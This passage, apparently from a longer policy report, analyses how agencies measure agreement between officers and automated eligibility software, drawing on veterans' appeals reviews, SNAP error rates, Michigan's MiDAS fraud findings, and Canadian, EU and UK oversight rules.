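Hiding the agreement rate from officers would probably achieve little, because they already notice how rarely an approval looks wrong, and an agency that publishes the rate can't hide it from its own staff. Some increase in their trust is also justified if the software is accurate. But officers may wrongly take 99.5% agreement to mean that 99.5% of approvals are correct, and stop looking for errors.

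Telling officers about the errors would be more useful. In the example above, the agency could show them the 13 wrong approvals and the evidence that revealed each one. It could add that about 117 similar ones probably went through unreviewed, and that the panel found errors that officers had missed too. An officer who learns that a cancelled visa can pass as good travel history knows what to look for during the admissibility check.

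Feedback to individual officers should be based on the panel's decision. If managers question officers whenever they disagree with the software, officers will learn to predict its answer, and agreement will rise even if their decisions get worse. For the same reason, performance reviews shouldn't include an officer's agreement rate. The agency should send feedback in batches some weeks later, so officers can't work out which files in their current queue belong to the sample.

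Feedback to the software needs the same caution. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that reads prostate biopsies, recommends using disagreements to update later versions only after careful labelling and independent validation. A visa model retrained on all 28 rejections would learn the officers' seven mistakes along with the corrections to the 13 real errors.

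An agency that is unsure how much to tell officers could randomly assign some offices to receive only the agreement rate and others only the error cases. It could then use seeded errors to compare how many wrong approvals each group catches.

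## How quality assurance of mass decisions has misled agencies

An agency learns little from quality reviews if its reviewers benefit from a good result or share the decision-makers' mistakes, even if it draws a good sample, keeps reviewers blind and calculates the rate correctly. American agencies have decades of experience with this problem, mostly from checking decisions that people made. At the veterans' appeals board and in the food assistance programme, reviewers produced an official accuracy or error rate for years before outsiders showed how misleading it could be. In Michigan, the unemployment agency re-examined its software's findings only after it had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

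### Reviewing veterans' appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals against benefits decisions, usually about disability. In 1998 it began a quality review programme in which staff attorneys read a random sample of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce remands, which are decisions the veterans' court sends back.

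The Board selected 5% to 10% of drafts for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike apart from the review itself. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this to test whether the review improved decisions. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the Board.

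Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress and the public that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a fellow. But when veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

These figures are less contradictory than they look, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal. If they appealed one in ten of the decisions that the team had passed, and the court sent back three-quarters of those, then at least 7.5% of the passed decisions had a fault that the court recognised. With another 6% of drafts failing the Board's own review, accuracy would be at most 87%, compared with a reported 94%. It could be much lower, since many veterans with a flawed decision never appeal. *Quality Assurance Systems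 in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites a finding from the earlier study that errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in cases overall.

Much of the gap comes from how the Board defines an error. Testifying for Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Curda (2023) explained in *VA Disability Benefits* that reviewers look only for errors they consider "undebatable", and that most of the team's attorneys and its chief must agree before an error counts. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals process, for an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a goal of 92%.

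The definition also limits how much good the review can do. If the court would send back 75 of every 100 appealed decisions and the reviewers flag eight of them, correcting all eight would still leave at least 67 that the court would send back. The judge also decides whether to act on the memo, and the Board doesn't track whether judges do.

The Board has a better defence than this suggests, because auditors themselves had pushed for a narrower definition of error, at least at first. GAO (2002) found that the Board's original measure understated accuracy because it counted faults, such as formatting errors, that would not lead the court to overturn or return a decision. Without them, the accuracy rate for fiscal year 2001 would have been 92%. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* later reported that the department had taken steps to fix the calculation.

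The Board also disputes that a remand proves it made a mistake. About three-quarters of the reasons for remands concern an inadequate explanation, which the Board calls a subjective standard, and many remands are agreed in mediation without a judge examining the case. This might explain why the review had no effect on remands, but if so, the programme was a poor way to achieve one of its two aims. Court officials also told Curda's team that when both sides agree to a remand, the department is generally acknowledging an error or a need for more information.

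Ho and his co-authors conclude that the programme's failure was "likely by design", because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board wanted to report. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, add that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. (David Ames once ran the review office and designed the pilot behind the article's proposals, so he has inside knowledge but also a stake in the argument.)

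The accuracy rate barely changed despite large changes in workload. SIEPR's opinion piece *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, when it reported 94% accuracy. The staff may have handled the extra work well, but a rate that stays that high while output grows by 62% is a good reason to check the measure. The Board made this difficult for later years because it misplaced the raw data for fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and a single official calculated the rate without anyone checking the work.

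Any agency that samples at random can copy Ho's test. In IRCC's visitor-visa pilot, officers fully reviewed a random 10% of automatic approvals. If those reviews catch wrong approvals, applicants who get a visa after review should break the conditions of their stay less often than those approved without one. If 1% of unreviewed visitors break their conditions and a full review would prevent a quarter of those breaches, IRCC would need about 12,000 sampled files to have 80% power to detect the difference. At ten files a day, that would take a little over three years. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, calls for periodic checks of this kind on whether quality assurance achieves its goals.

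### Counting errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while states decide who is eligible and how much they receive. A state's payment error rate is the sum of its overpayments and underpayments as a share of the benefits it issues.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks this in two stages, as Gil Harden, its assistant inspector general for audit, told a Senate committee. State reviewers re-examine a random sample of households, federal reviewers re-examine some of the same cases, and the department combines the results. USDA says states review 50,000 cases a year and its own staff re-examine about half of them. The veterans' board has nothing comparable in its own review programme.

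Even so, the first reviewers work for the state, which has an interest in a low error rate. USDA OIG's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), an audit covering fiscal years 2011 and 2012, reportedly found that state reviewers and consultants hired by the states were reducing the number of errors that states reported. The department had begun its own analysis before the audit came out and also found problems. In a briefing note, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, it said it expected to assign error rates to a number of states "engaged in biased practices".

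USDA OIG auditors questioned $184 million in costs. One of their recommendations concerned the error tolerance, the amount below which a payment mistake doesn't count. If mistakes under $50 don't count, a reviewer can remove a $52 mistake from the error rate by recalculating it as $49. Eight years later, USDA was still proposing fixes in *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023).

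A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, has since given states far more reason to want a low error rate. From fiscal year 2028, a state with a rate of at least 6% but below 8% must pay 5% of its SNAP benefits (Brookings, *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25*, 2026), and states with higher rates must pay 10% or 15% (Koons, *Iowa one of nine states that won't have to match portion*, 2026). USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, and only nine states were below 6%. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, according to Grocery Dive.

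The 50,000 reviews average roughly 940 for each state or territory in the programme. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses an error rate that counts cases instead of dollars. If a state that distributes $2 billion a year has 57 errors in 940 cases, its rate is 6.06% and it owes $100 million, whereas 56 errors would put the rate at 5.96% and it would owe nothing. A state employee could therefore save the state $100 million by deciding one borderline case differently, unless a federal reviewer also checks that case. The sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

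The law also gives states with very high error rates more time. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, at over 23%, and several other states will start paying later, and that states with a rate of at least 13.34% in 2026 could have payments delayed until fiscal year 2030. Few administrators would aim for such a rate, but a state that cut its rate from 14% to 13% would have to pay sooner.

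States can respond honestly, and many say they will hire more staff to prevent errors, but it will still be hard to tell from the error rate whether that has worked. APHSA (2026), which represents state human services agencies, warns that the rate can fluctuate significantly and that the 2025 figures mostly predate the law. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* notes that nearly a quarter of states lowered their rate by at least one point between 2024 and 2025. On the simplified arithmetic above, about a quarter of states would appear to improve that much by chance even if nothing had changed.

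Comparing state and federal findings on the same cases would be more informative. If both sets of reviewers find fewer errors, the state is probably making fewer. If only the state's reviewers find fewer, they have probably become more lenient.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, MiDAS searched the agency's records for possible fraud, then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that the recipient might have had no reason to check. The person had ten days to answer before a letter announced the charge. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds to recover the benefits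 plus a 400% penalty. In most cases, nobody at the agency reviewed any of these steps.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud findings in this period. The agency re-examined 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). One cause was a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

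Nobody had looked at those cases before the software decided them. The agency then turned to about 28,000 others in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had re-examined 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) gave the share as about 44%. The difference between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the agency hadn't assigned cases to them at random, and they may have received the more obvious frauds.

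The agency traced 72% of the reversals to the practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would show earnings of $500 a week for all 13 weeks. An honest claimant would therefore appear to have worked while unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

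Without the reversals for averaged wages, the agency would have overturned about 13% of the re-examined cases. Most of the failure therefore came from a bad rule, which staff applied or at least left in place. In a 2014 comparison, staff and the software would probably have agreed on thousands of wrong findings, and the agreement rate would have looked good.

Some people whose fraud findings the agency reversed may still have committed fraud. The agency reverses an averaged-wage case unless the employer supplies a weekly breakdown, and employers often don't. A reversal therefore means the agency lacks evidence of fraud, which is reason enough not to take someone's wages.

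The 93% figure may not apply to every case that MiDAS decided alone. A document on file with the Maryland General Assembly gives a later count of 40,195 such cases, with 85% wrong. If these include the first 22,427, about 74% of the rest were wrong. That rate is still terrible, but the difference shows why nobody should project the error rate from a first batch onto the remaining cases unless the batch was random.

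University of Michigan STPP (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. They waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. According to the AI Incident Database, a new state law bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification. Human verification should catch missing data, but it would not have caught the averaging rule if the verifiers accepted the rule.

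### When a good result pays

An agency that compares officers' decisions with software can create the same incentives as SNAP, even when no money is at stake. A manager who has promised 99% agreement may ask officers to recheck the files on which they disagreed with the system. Some disagreements are slips, but if nobody rechecks the agreements too, the rate can only go up. In the illustrative sample of 5,500 files, persuading officers to withdraw ten of the 28 disagreements would raise agreement from 99.5% to 99.7%.

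The agency could detect this from the log of changed findings, because nearly all the changes would be in one direction. It can prevent it by calculating the rate from officers' first recorded findings and leaving later corrections to the panel that makes the reference decisions. The review unit should also report to someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on the result.

If the agency suspects its review unit of leniency, it can give some of the same files to outside reviewers who don't know the unit's findings. Suppose the two groups differ on 20 files, and the unit's answer makes the software look better on 17 of them. If differences were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that favourable to the software would happen about once in 800 tries. The outside reviewers may just be stricter, though, so the panel still has to read the 20 files.

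Results that never miss a target are another warning sign. If true agreement is 99.5% and officers review 300 files a month, the monthly rate will fall below a 99% target by chance about one month in fifteen. Five years without a miss would happen less than 2% of the time. An agency can make a target less tempting by attaching no reward or penalty to it, and by tracking how many seeded errors officers catch. If agreement rises after the agency sets a target and officers catch fewer seeded errors, the officers are probably giving the answer management wants.

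The choice of whom to review can also change decisions. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration aimed a review programme at judges who were particularly inclined to grant benefits. Lawsuits and a political backlash eventually ended it, as Ho and colleagues recount in their 2021 report. An eligibility agency would invite the same complaint if it reviewed only the officers who dispute the software's approvals, or only those who never do. It could avoid this by drawing files at random from every officer.

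### Which errors and which files count

An agency that compares officers' decisions with an automated system's could adopt a standard like the Board's "undebatable" one. Suppose the panel finds 13 wrong approvals in the illustrative sample, but the agency counts only the four that every panel member calls obvious. The agency can then report an error rate of 0.07%, although its panel found 0.24%. A growing gap between the disputes officers raise and the errors the agency counts would reveal the undercounting. The agency should publish both numbers and settle the definition of an error before anyone sees the results.

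Reviewers can also apply a standard more loosely while its wording stays the same. According to the 2021 report, this happened at one agency under pressure to improve its figures. To detect this, an agency can slip a batch of old files back into the reviewers' queue each year. If reviewers now pass files that they failed three years ago, and the policy hasn't changed, they have become more lenient. Reviewers should also assess some of the same files separately, because an average can hide the difference between a strict reviewer and one who passes everything.

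A forgiving standard also hides inconsistency. Ho and his co-authors mention two Social Security judges in the same office who granted 89% and 19% of claims. If most of those claims were debatable, both judges could score well under a standard like the Board's. The Board rejected only one of GAO's recommendations, which was to study the consistency of its judges' decisions.

Reviewers can also lower an error rate by leaving files out. In the SNAP example, setting aside one of the 57 errors as "incomplete" would bring the state's rate down to 5.96%, the same as reclassifying it. An agency should be suspicious if reviewers drop far more files under one rule than under others, or if they drop more files as the disagreement rate falls.

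The best safeguard is to have a different team finish a random selection of the dropped files. Of the 60 unresolved files in the illustrative sample, the team might complete 30 and reject 9. That implies about 18 rejections among all 60, which would raise the disagreement rate from 0.5% to about 0.8%. The agency also has to keep the list of files it originally drew, or nobody will know which ones are missing.

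### Rules that everyone believes

Michigan's averaging rule is harder to guard against, because it can persist even when nobody is lenient or dishonest. IRCC's machine-learned tools can pick up officers' habits from past decisions, but staff can also write a mistaken assumption into a rule and then rely on the same assumption when they check the rule's results.

High agreement between officers and the automated assessment is a warning sign when problems appear elsewhere. In Michigan, for example, unemployment lawyers noticed a sharp rise in appeals. Applicants won't appeal automatic approvals, so an immigration department would have to look for clusters of wrong approvals that come to light later.

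The agency needs someone from outside to ask what evidence supports the rule itself, as the Department of Labor did with averaged wages. More reviewers from the same office wouldn't help. The agency should also check a few cases against original evidence that neither officers nor the software normally use. A week-by-week pay record from one employer would have been enough to show how averaging could make an honest claimant look suspicious.

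### What imperfect review still achieves

The veterans' board would be worse off without any review. Its attorneys found mistakes in 144 drafts in a single year, in time for judges to correct them. Across fiscal years 2020 to 2022, the most common error, at 31% of the total, was sending a case back for unnecessary work, which would have kept veterans waiting longer. Jurisdiction errors fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% in fiscal year 2022. Board officials didn't know why, so if the drop was an improvement, they wouldn't know how to repeat it.

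SNAP's reviewers can't be hiding every error, since they and their federal counterparts found a national error rate well above the 6% threshold. States must also correct the individual errors they find, including by paying households what they are owed. At the Social Security Administration, quality review showed that some persistent errors came from ambiguous policy, which the agency then clarified.

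Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that outside reviewers usually know less about the work, and that decision-makers may ignore feedback from people they don't respect. Experienced colleagues know the work but may hesitate to criticise a friend or a superior. They also have their own cases to decide, and Social Security's quality reviewers struggled to complete reviews because of pressure to produce. USDA has outsiders repeat half of all reviews, which few agencies could afford.

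A much smaller outside check can still reveal a serious failure. Outside reviewers would need 50 hours a year to spend 15 minutes on each of 200 files that officers and software both approved. If they recognise every wrong approval they see, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one when 2% of the approved files are wrong, and a 63% chance when 0.5% are.

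## What the rules require and what agencies publish

Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have rules on how agencies monitor automated decisions or the people who review them. None sets an agreement rate that agencies must reach, or clearly requires them to publish their own rate.

Canada's rules apply whether or not an officer makes the final decision. European and British data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision is "solely automated", so an agency there may have to show that its officers do more than pass on the software's finding. A very high agreement rate can then count against the agency.

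### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees government administration, requires federal departments to follow its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, and the guide's examples include decisions on eligibility and admissibility for entry to Canada. IRCC must therefore follow the directive even though its officers make the final decisions.

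The main monitoring duty is in section 6.3.2. In the version that took effect in April 2023, departments must monitor a system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis" to guard against unintentional results and check that the system complies with the law. They must also document its decisions to support this monitoring. Each department chooses its own method and schedule. A daily blind sample is a good method, but tracking approval rates and complaints would probably also comply.

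A later proposal came closer to requiring an override rate. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a new section 6.3.3, under which departments would document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. But a department could log 40 overrides without recording whether officers had reviewed 400 outputs or 40,000, so the log wouldn't necessarily give a rate. The department could also leave the blind sample out of the log, since an officer who never saw the software's finding hasn't overridden it.

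The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to "enhance testing and monitoring", according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The final text does not follow the proposal exactly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated October 2025, lists monitoring as section 6.3.2, as in the proposal, but gender-based analysis as 6.3.8 instead of 6.3.7. Anyone relying on the override clause should therefore quote the directive in force, not the consultation draft.

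### Overrides in the impact assessment

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Departments have to answer yes or no on whether people can override the system and whether there is a process for logging overrides. Neither question requires them to report how many overrides they logged.

The answers affect the system's score, which determines its impact level from I to IV. Suppose a system has 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for protective measures, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts the system in Level II.

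In the 2023 version, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Levels I and II. A department can therefore reduce its obligations by promising safeguards, including an override log, even if nobody ever analyses the log. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to supply evidence for their answers, which should discourage empty promises if someone requests that evidence.

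IRCC leaves final decisions in its Level II visitor-visa system to officers, which goes beyond the 2023 minimum for that level. Das and colleagues found that the system's assessment describes override logging, audit trails and bias testing, but only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The assessment does not show how often officers disagree with the software or why.

### Peer review and public reporting

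Systems at Level II or above also need a peer review. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the review or a summary before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents, but they don't have to reproduce the system's outputs.

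At that stage there are no live decisions to compare. Reviewers can still ask how the department will draw its sample and keep officers blind. The reviewers of the working-holiday model asked for a clearer quality assurance plan. Someone else has to check later whether the department followed the plan and what it found.

Once a system launches, section 6.5.1 requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently it meets the programme's objectives. An agreement rate would be useful evidence of effectiveness, but a department could report faster processing instead. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's wiki page for departments, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still listed guidance on this reporting as "upcoming" during the 2024 consultation, more than five years after the directive took effect.

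The consultation draft would have added two useful disclosures: an annual summary of departments' reporting, published by the Secretariat, and "results of any reviews or audits" in each system's public explanation. The phrase "reviews or audits" could reasonably cover a blind sample.

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* reported that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, although penalties can in principle include fines for individuals. It also warned that automation bias could interfere with human review. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, wrote the paper before the 2023 amendments, when departments had published only five impact assessments.

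### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that authorities use to decide on benefits, visas, asylum and residence permits. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the systems according to the maker's instructions. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At the visitor-visa pilot's pace of ten files a day, an agency needs more than six months to detect a doubling of a 0.5% disagreement rate, so it should keep its logs for longer.

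Neither article requires an agency to measure, report or publish an agreement or override rate. An agency could train its officers on automation bias and give them a button to reverse the system's output without ever finding out whether they defer to that output.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as automated eligibility assessment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

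Some eligibility software will fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. If IRCC's tools operated in the EU, the Act would probably cover the machine-learned visitor-visa models but not the work permit tools that officers wrote. An agency has just as much reason to check rule-based systems, as Michigan's wage-averaging rule showed.

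### When an officer's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the restriction by having an officer sign every decision.

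A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and an agreement rate alone can't show whether that test is met. A bank that examined every applicant independently might still reach the same answer as the score 95% of the time. An agency would need to compare blind agreement with agreement when officers can see the assessment to distinguish independent judgment from reliance on it.

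For an immigration department, the ruling matters most for applicants the software did not approve. If officers refused people largely because the software had put them in a higher tier, an applicant in the EU could argue that the sorting was the decision. IRCC's rule that its software never refuses anyone would be a weaker defence in the EU than it sounds.

Green cites European and British guidance warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An agency that advertises 99.5% agreement could therefore have that figure used as evidence that its decisions are solely automated. If the reviews were blind, the agency could answer that officers can't rubber-stamp a finding they haven't seen. If officers knew the finding, the agency would need other evidence that they had examined the files, such as whether they caught seeded errors or which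 documents they opened.

Recent European guidance focuses on how agencies organise human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. The law firm DLA Piper says it covers logs, performance indicators, investigation of failures and officers' authority to override or suspend a system. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes similar Dutch guidance from July 2025, which calls for manageable workloads and continuous monitoring through metrics. An override rate would be an obvious metric to include, but such guidance doesn't legally require agencies to publish it.

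### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22C, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can define that phrase more closely in secondary legislation, according to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys.

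The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the person reviewing a decision needs the power to reject the software's finding and must understand the basis for it well enough to question it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, adds that review should be timely and competent. It also notes that many decisions outside Article 22 still require human review and transparency.

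IRCC's visitor-visa arrangement would do badly on this test. Officers don't know the triage rules, so they can't fully understand the basis of an approval, and they normally don't review eligibility on Tier 1 files. A British regulator could well find no meaningful human involvement in the eligibility finding on those files, though it would find some in the admissibility check. A British agency with the same arrangement might do better to accept that the eligibility finding is automated and provide the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

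The 2025 Act does not require agencies to measure or publish an override rate. The ICO's 2020 guidance on AI came closest to this, as it described analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs as a key part of monitoring risk. It also treated routine agreement as a problem when reviewers couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed the outputs, which is a fairer test than the agreement rate alone.

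### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms reliably, and he also argues that requiring oversight can keep flawed systems in use. Critics object that a system makes mistakes, the agency replies that a human can override it, and the system stays in place with the same faults. When it causes harm, people blame the person who followed the output rather than the managers who chose the system.

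He gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for its objectivity and precision but called it only a "second opinion" when people complained. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also thinks calls for frequent overrides are misguided. If officials trust a system so little that they want staff to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

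Agreement rates can legitimise a system in the same way. An agency can present a high rate as proof that the software is accurate and a low one as proof that officers are in control. It can avoid this by stating beforehand what result would make it suspend a rule.

At IRCC, a Director General is accountable for every automatic eligibility approval, which partly answers the point about blame. But the department also assures the public that an officer makes each final decision, without always mentioning that the officer normally doesn't reassess eligibility. If an approved visitor turns out to have used forged documents, the officer who did the admissibility check is still the easiest person to blame.

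Another of Green's objections, that a score is pointless if it never changes a decision, applies less to IRCC. Green was responding to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which upheld a prison sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the defendant's risk score. For routine visas, the purpose is to reach the decision an officer would have reached, but faster.

The evidence on human oversight is also less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline staff overrode many wrong scores. In Poland, some counsellors recognised bad profiles but had little time or incentive to change them, and an agency can provide both. Green calls it an open question how far better design could help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but he doubts that training or design could solve the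 problem fully.

In addition to human oversight, Canada's directive requires bias testing and peer review before launch. Those measures come too early to show how officers behave once they are used to the software.

None of these replies undermines Green's demand that agencies produce evidence before they rely on human review. The EDPS (2025) similarly warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. A seeded test would meet Green's demand much better than a statement that officers can override the system.

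### What the courts have examined

Canadian courts have had little reason to examine agreement rates. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a work permit refusal and raised concerns about Chinook, the spreadsheet tool officers use to process files. The Federal Court held that a visa officer, not the software, had made the decision. It said it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether artificial intelligence had played a part.

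On that approach, whether a refusal is upheld depends on whether it was reasonable, regardless of the agreement rate. That seems right for an individual case. IRCC's rate is also based on approved files, so it provides little information about someone whom an officer refused.

Challenges to single refusals are unlikely to make the department's monitoring data public, though a challenge to the whole system might. The prison service lost *Ewert v. Canada* over risk assessments it had not validated, but that case rested on a duty in prison legislation to take reasonable steps to keep information accurate, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to visas.

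### What IRCC discloses, and to whom

IRCC publishes its impact assessments, peer review summaries and descriptions of the sample check, but not its triage rules, which it withholds even from its own officers. It has a reasonable case for keeping the rules secret, because applicants who knew which travel history led to automatic approval could tailor their applications or forge the evidence. That reason doesn't apply to publishing the number of times officers disagree with the automated assessments.

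The visitor-visa assessment also plays down the system's potential effects on people. Das and colleagues note that it rates the impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the system only sorts applications and approves eligibility. To compare this rating with applicants' experience, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, but only about 5% were in groups of posts specifically about visitor visas.

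In those posts, people tried to work out how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up and how long others had waited. One said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds when the friend had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada. Another wanted her parents with her before her baby was due and worried that a second refusal would hurt later applications.

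Reddit users aren't a representative sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and the posts don't show that the software caused any of these refusals or delays. But they show that an agreement rate would be of little use to most applicants. The traveller with the layover, for example, needed to know why C$1,500 wasn't enough. Parliament, auditors and researchers need the monitoring results, so a department should disclose those as well as give applicants the reasons for its decisions.

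### The minimum public report

An agency could publish the results of its comparison on one page. The entries below use the invented sample of 5,500 visitor-visa files from the earlier sections.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 5,500 files, which a computer drew at random from 55,000 automatic approvals |
| Blinding | Officers decided without seeing the approval, and the agency tested whether they could guess it |
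| Disagreements | 28, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.35% to 0.73%), including 10 of the 100 files from country C |
| Reasons | A panel found 13 software errors, seven officer errors and eight files on which neither was wrong |
| Action | The agency suspended the travel-history rule and re-examined 140 past approvals |

The sample entry should also give the dates, the model version and the number of files that never reached a finding. If the agency took extra files from some groups, it should publish the weighted rate as well as the raw counts.

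In the second entry, the agency should describe what reviewers saw on the screen and how the files reached them. "Officers reviewed the files" is not enough, because it could describe either blind or open review. If the agency's test showed that officers could often tell which files the software had approved, it should publish that too.

Readers need figures on disagreements by nationality, rule and model version, with the number of files for each. The agency can refer to rules by code to keep their content secret. If a group is so small that its figures might identify someone, the agency can combine figures from several periods instead of leaving the group out. It should also publish the share of each group's applications that the software approved, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

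When it reports the reasons for disagreement, the agency should give both the number of disputed files (28) and the number of confirmed software errors (13). It should also report how many of the agreed files the panel checked and what the panel found. Otherwise, readers will assume that agreement means the approval was correct.

An agency that presents the comparison as a safeguard against over-reliance has to add the result of a test in which officers could see the software's finding. Otherwise it should drop the claim.

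The agency should publish the report on a fixed schedule, even after months with poor results. A Canadian department could post it beside the impact assessment on the government's open data portal. The entry on action should include decisions not to act. For example, if officers rejected ten of the 100 sampled approvals for country C and the agency left that country's rules unchanged, it should explain why.
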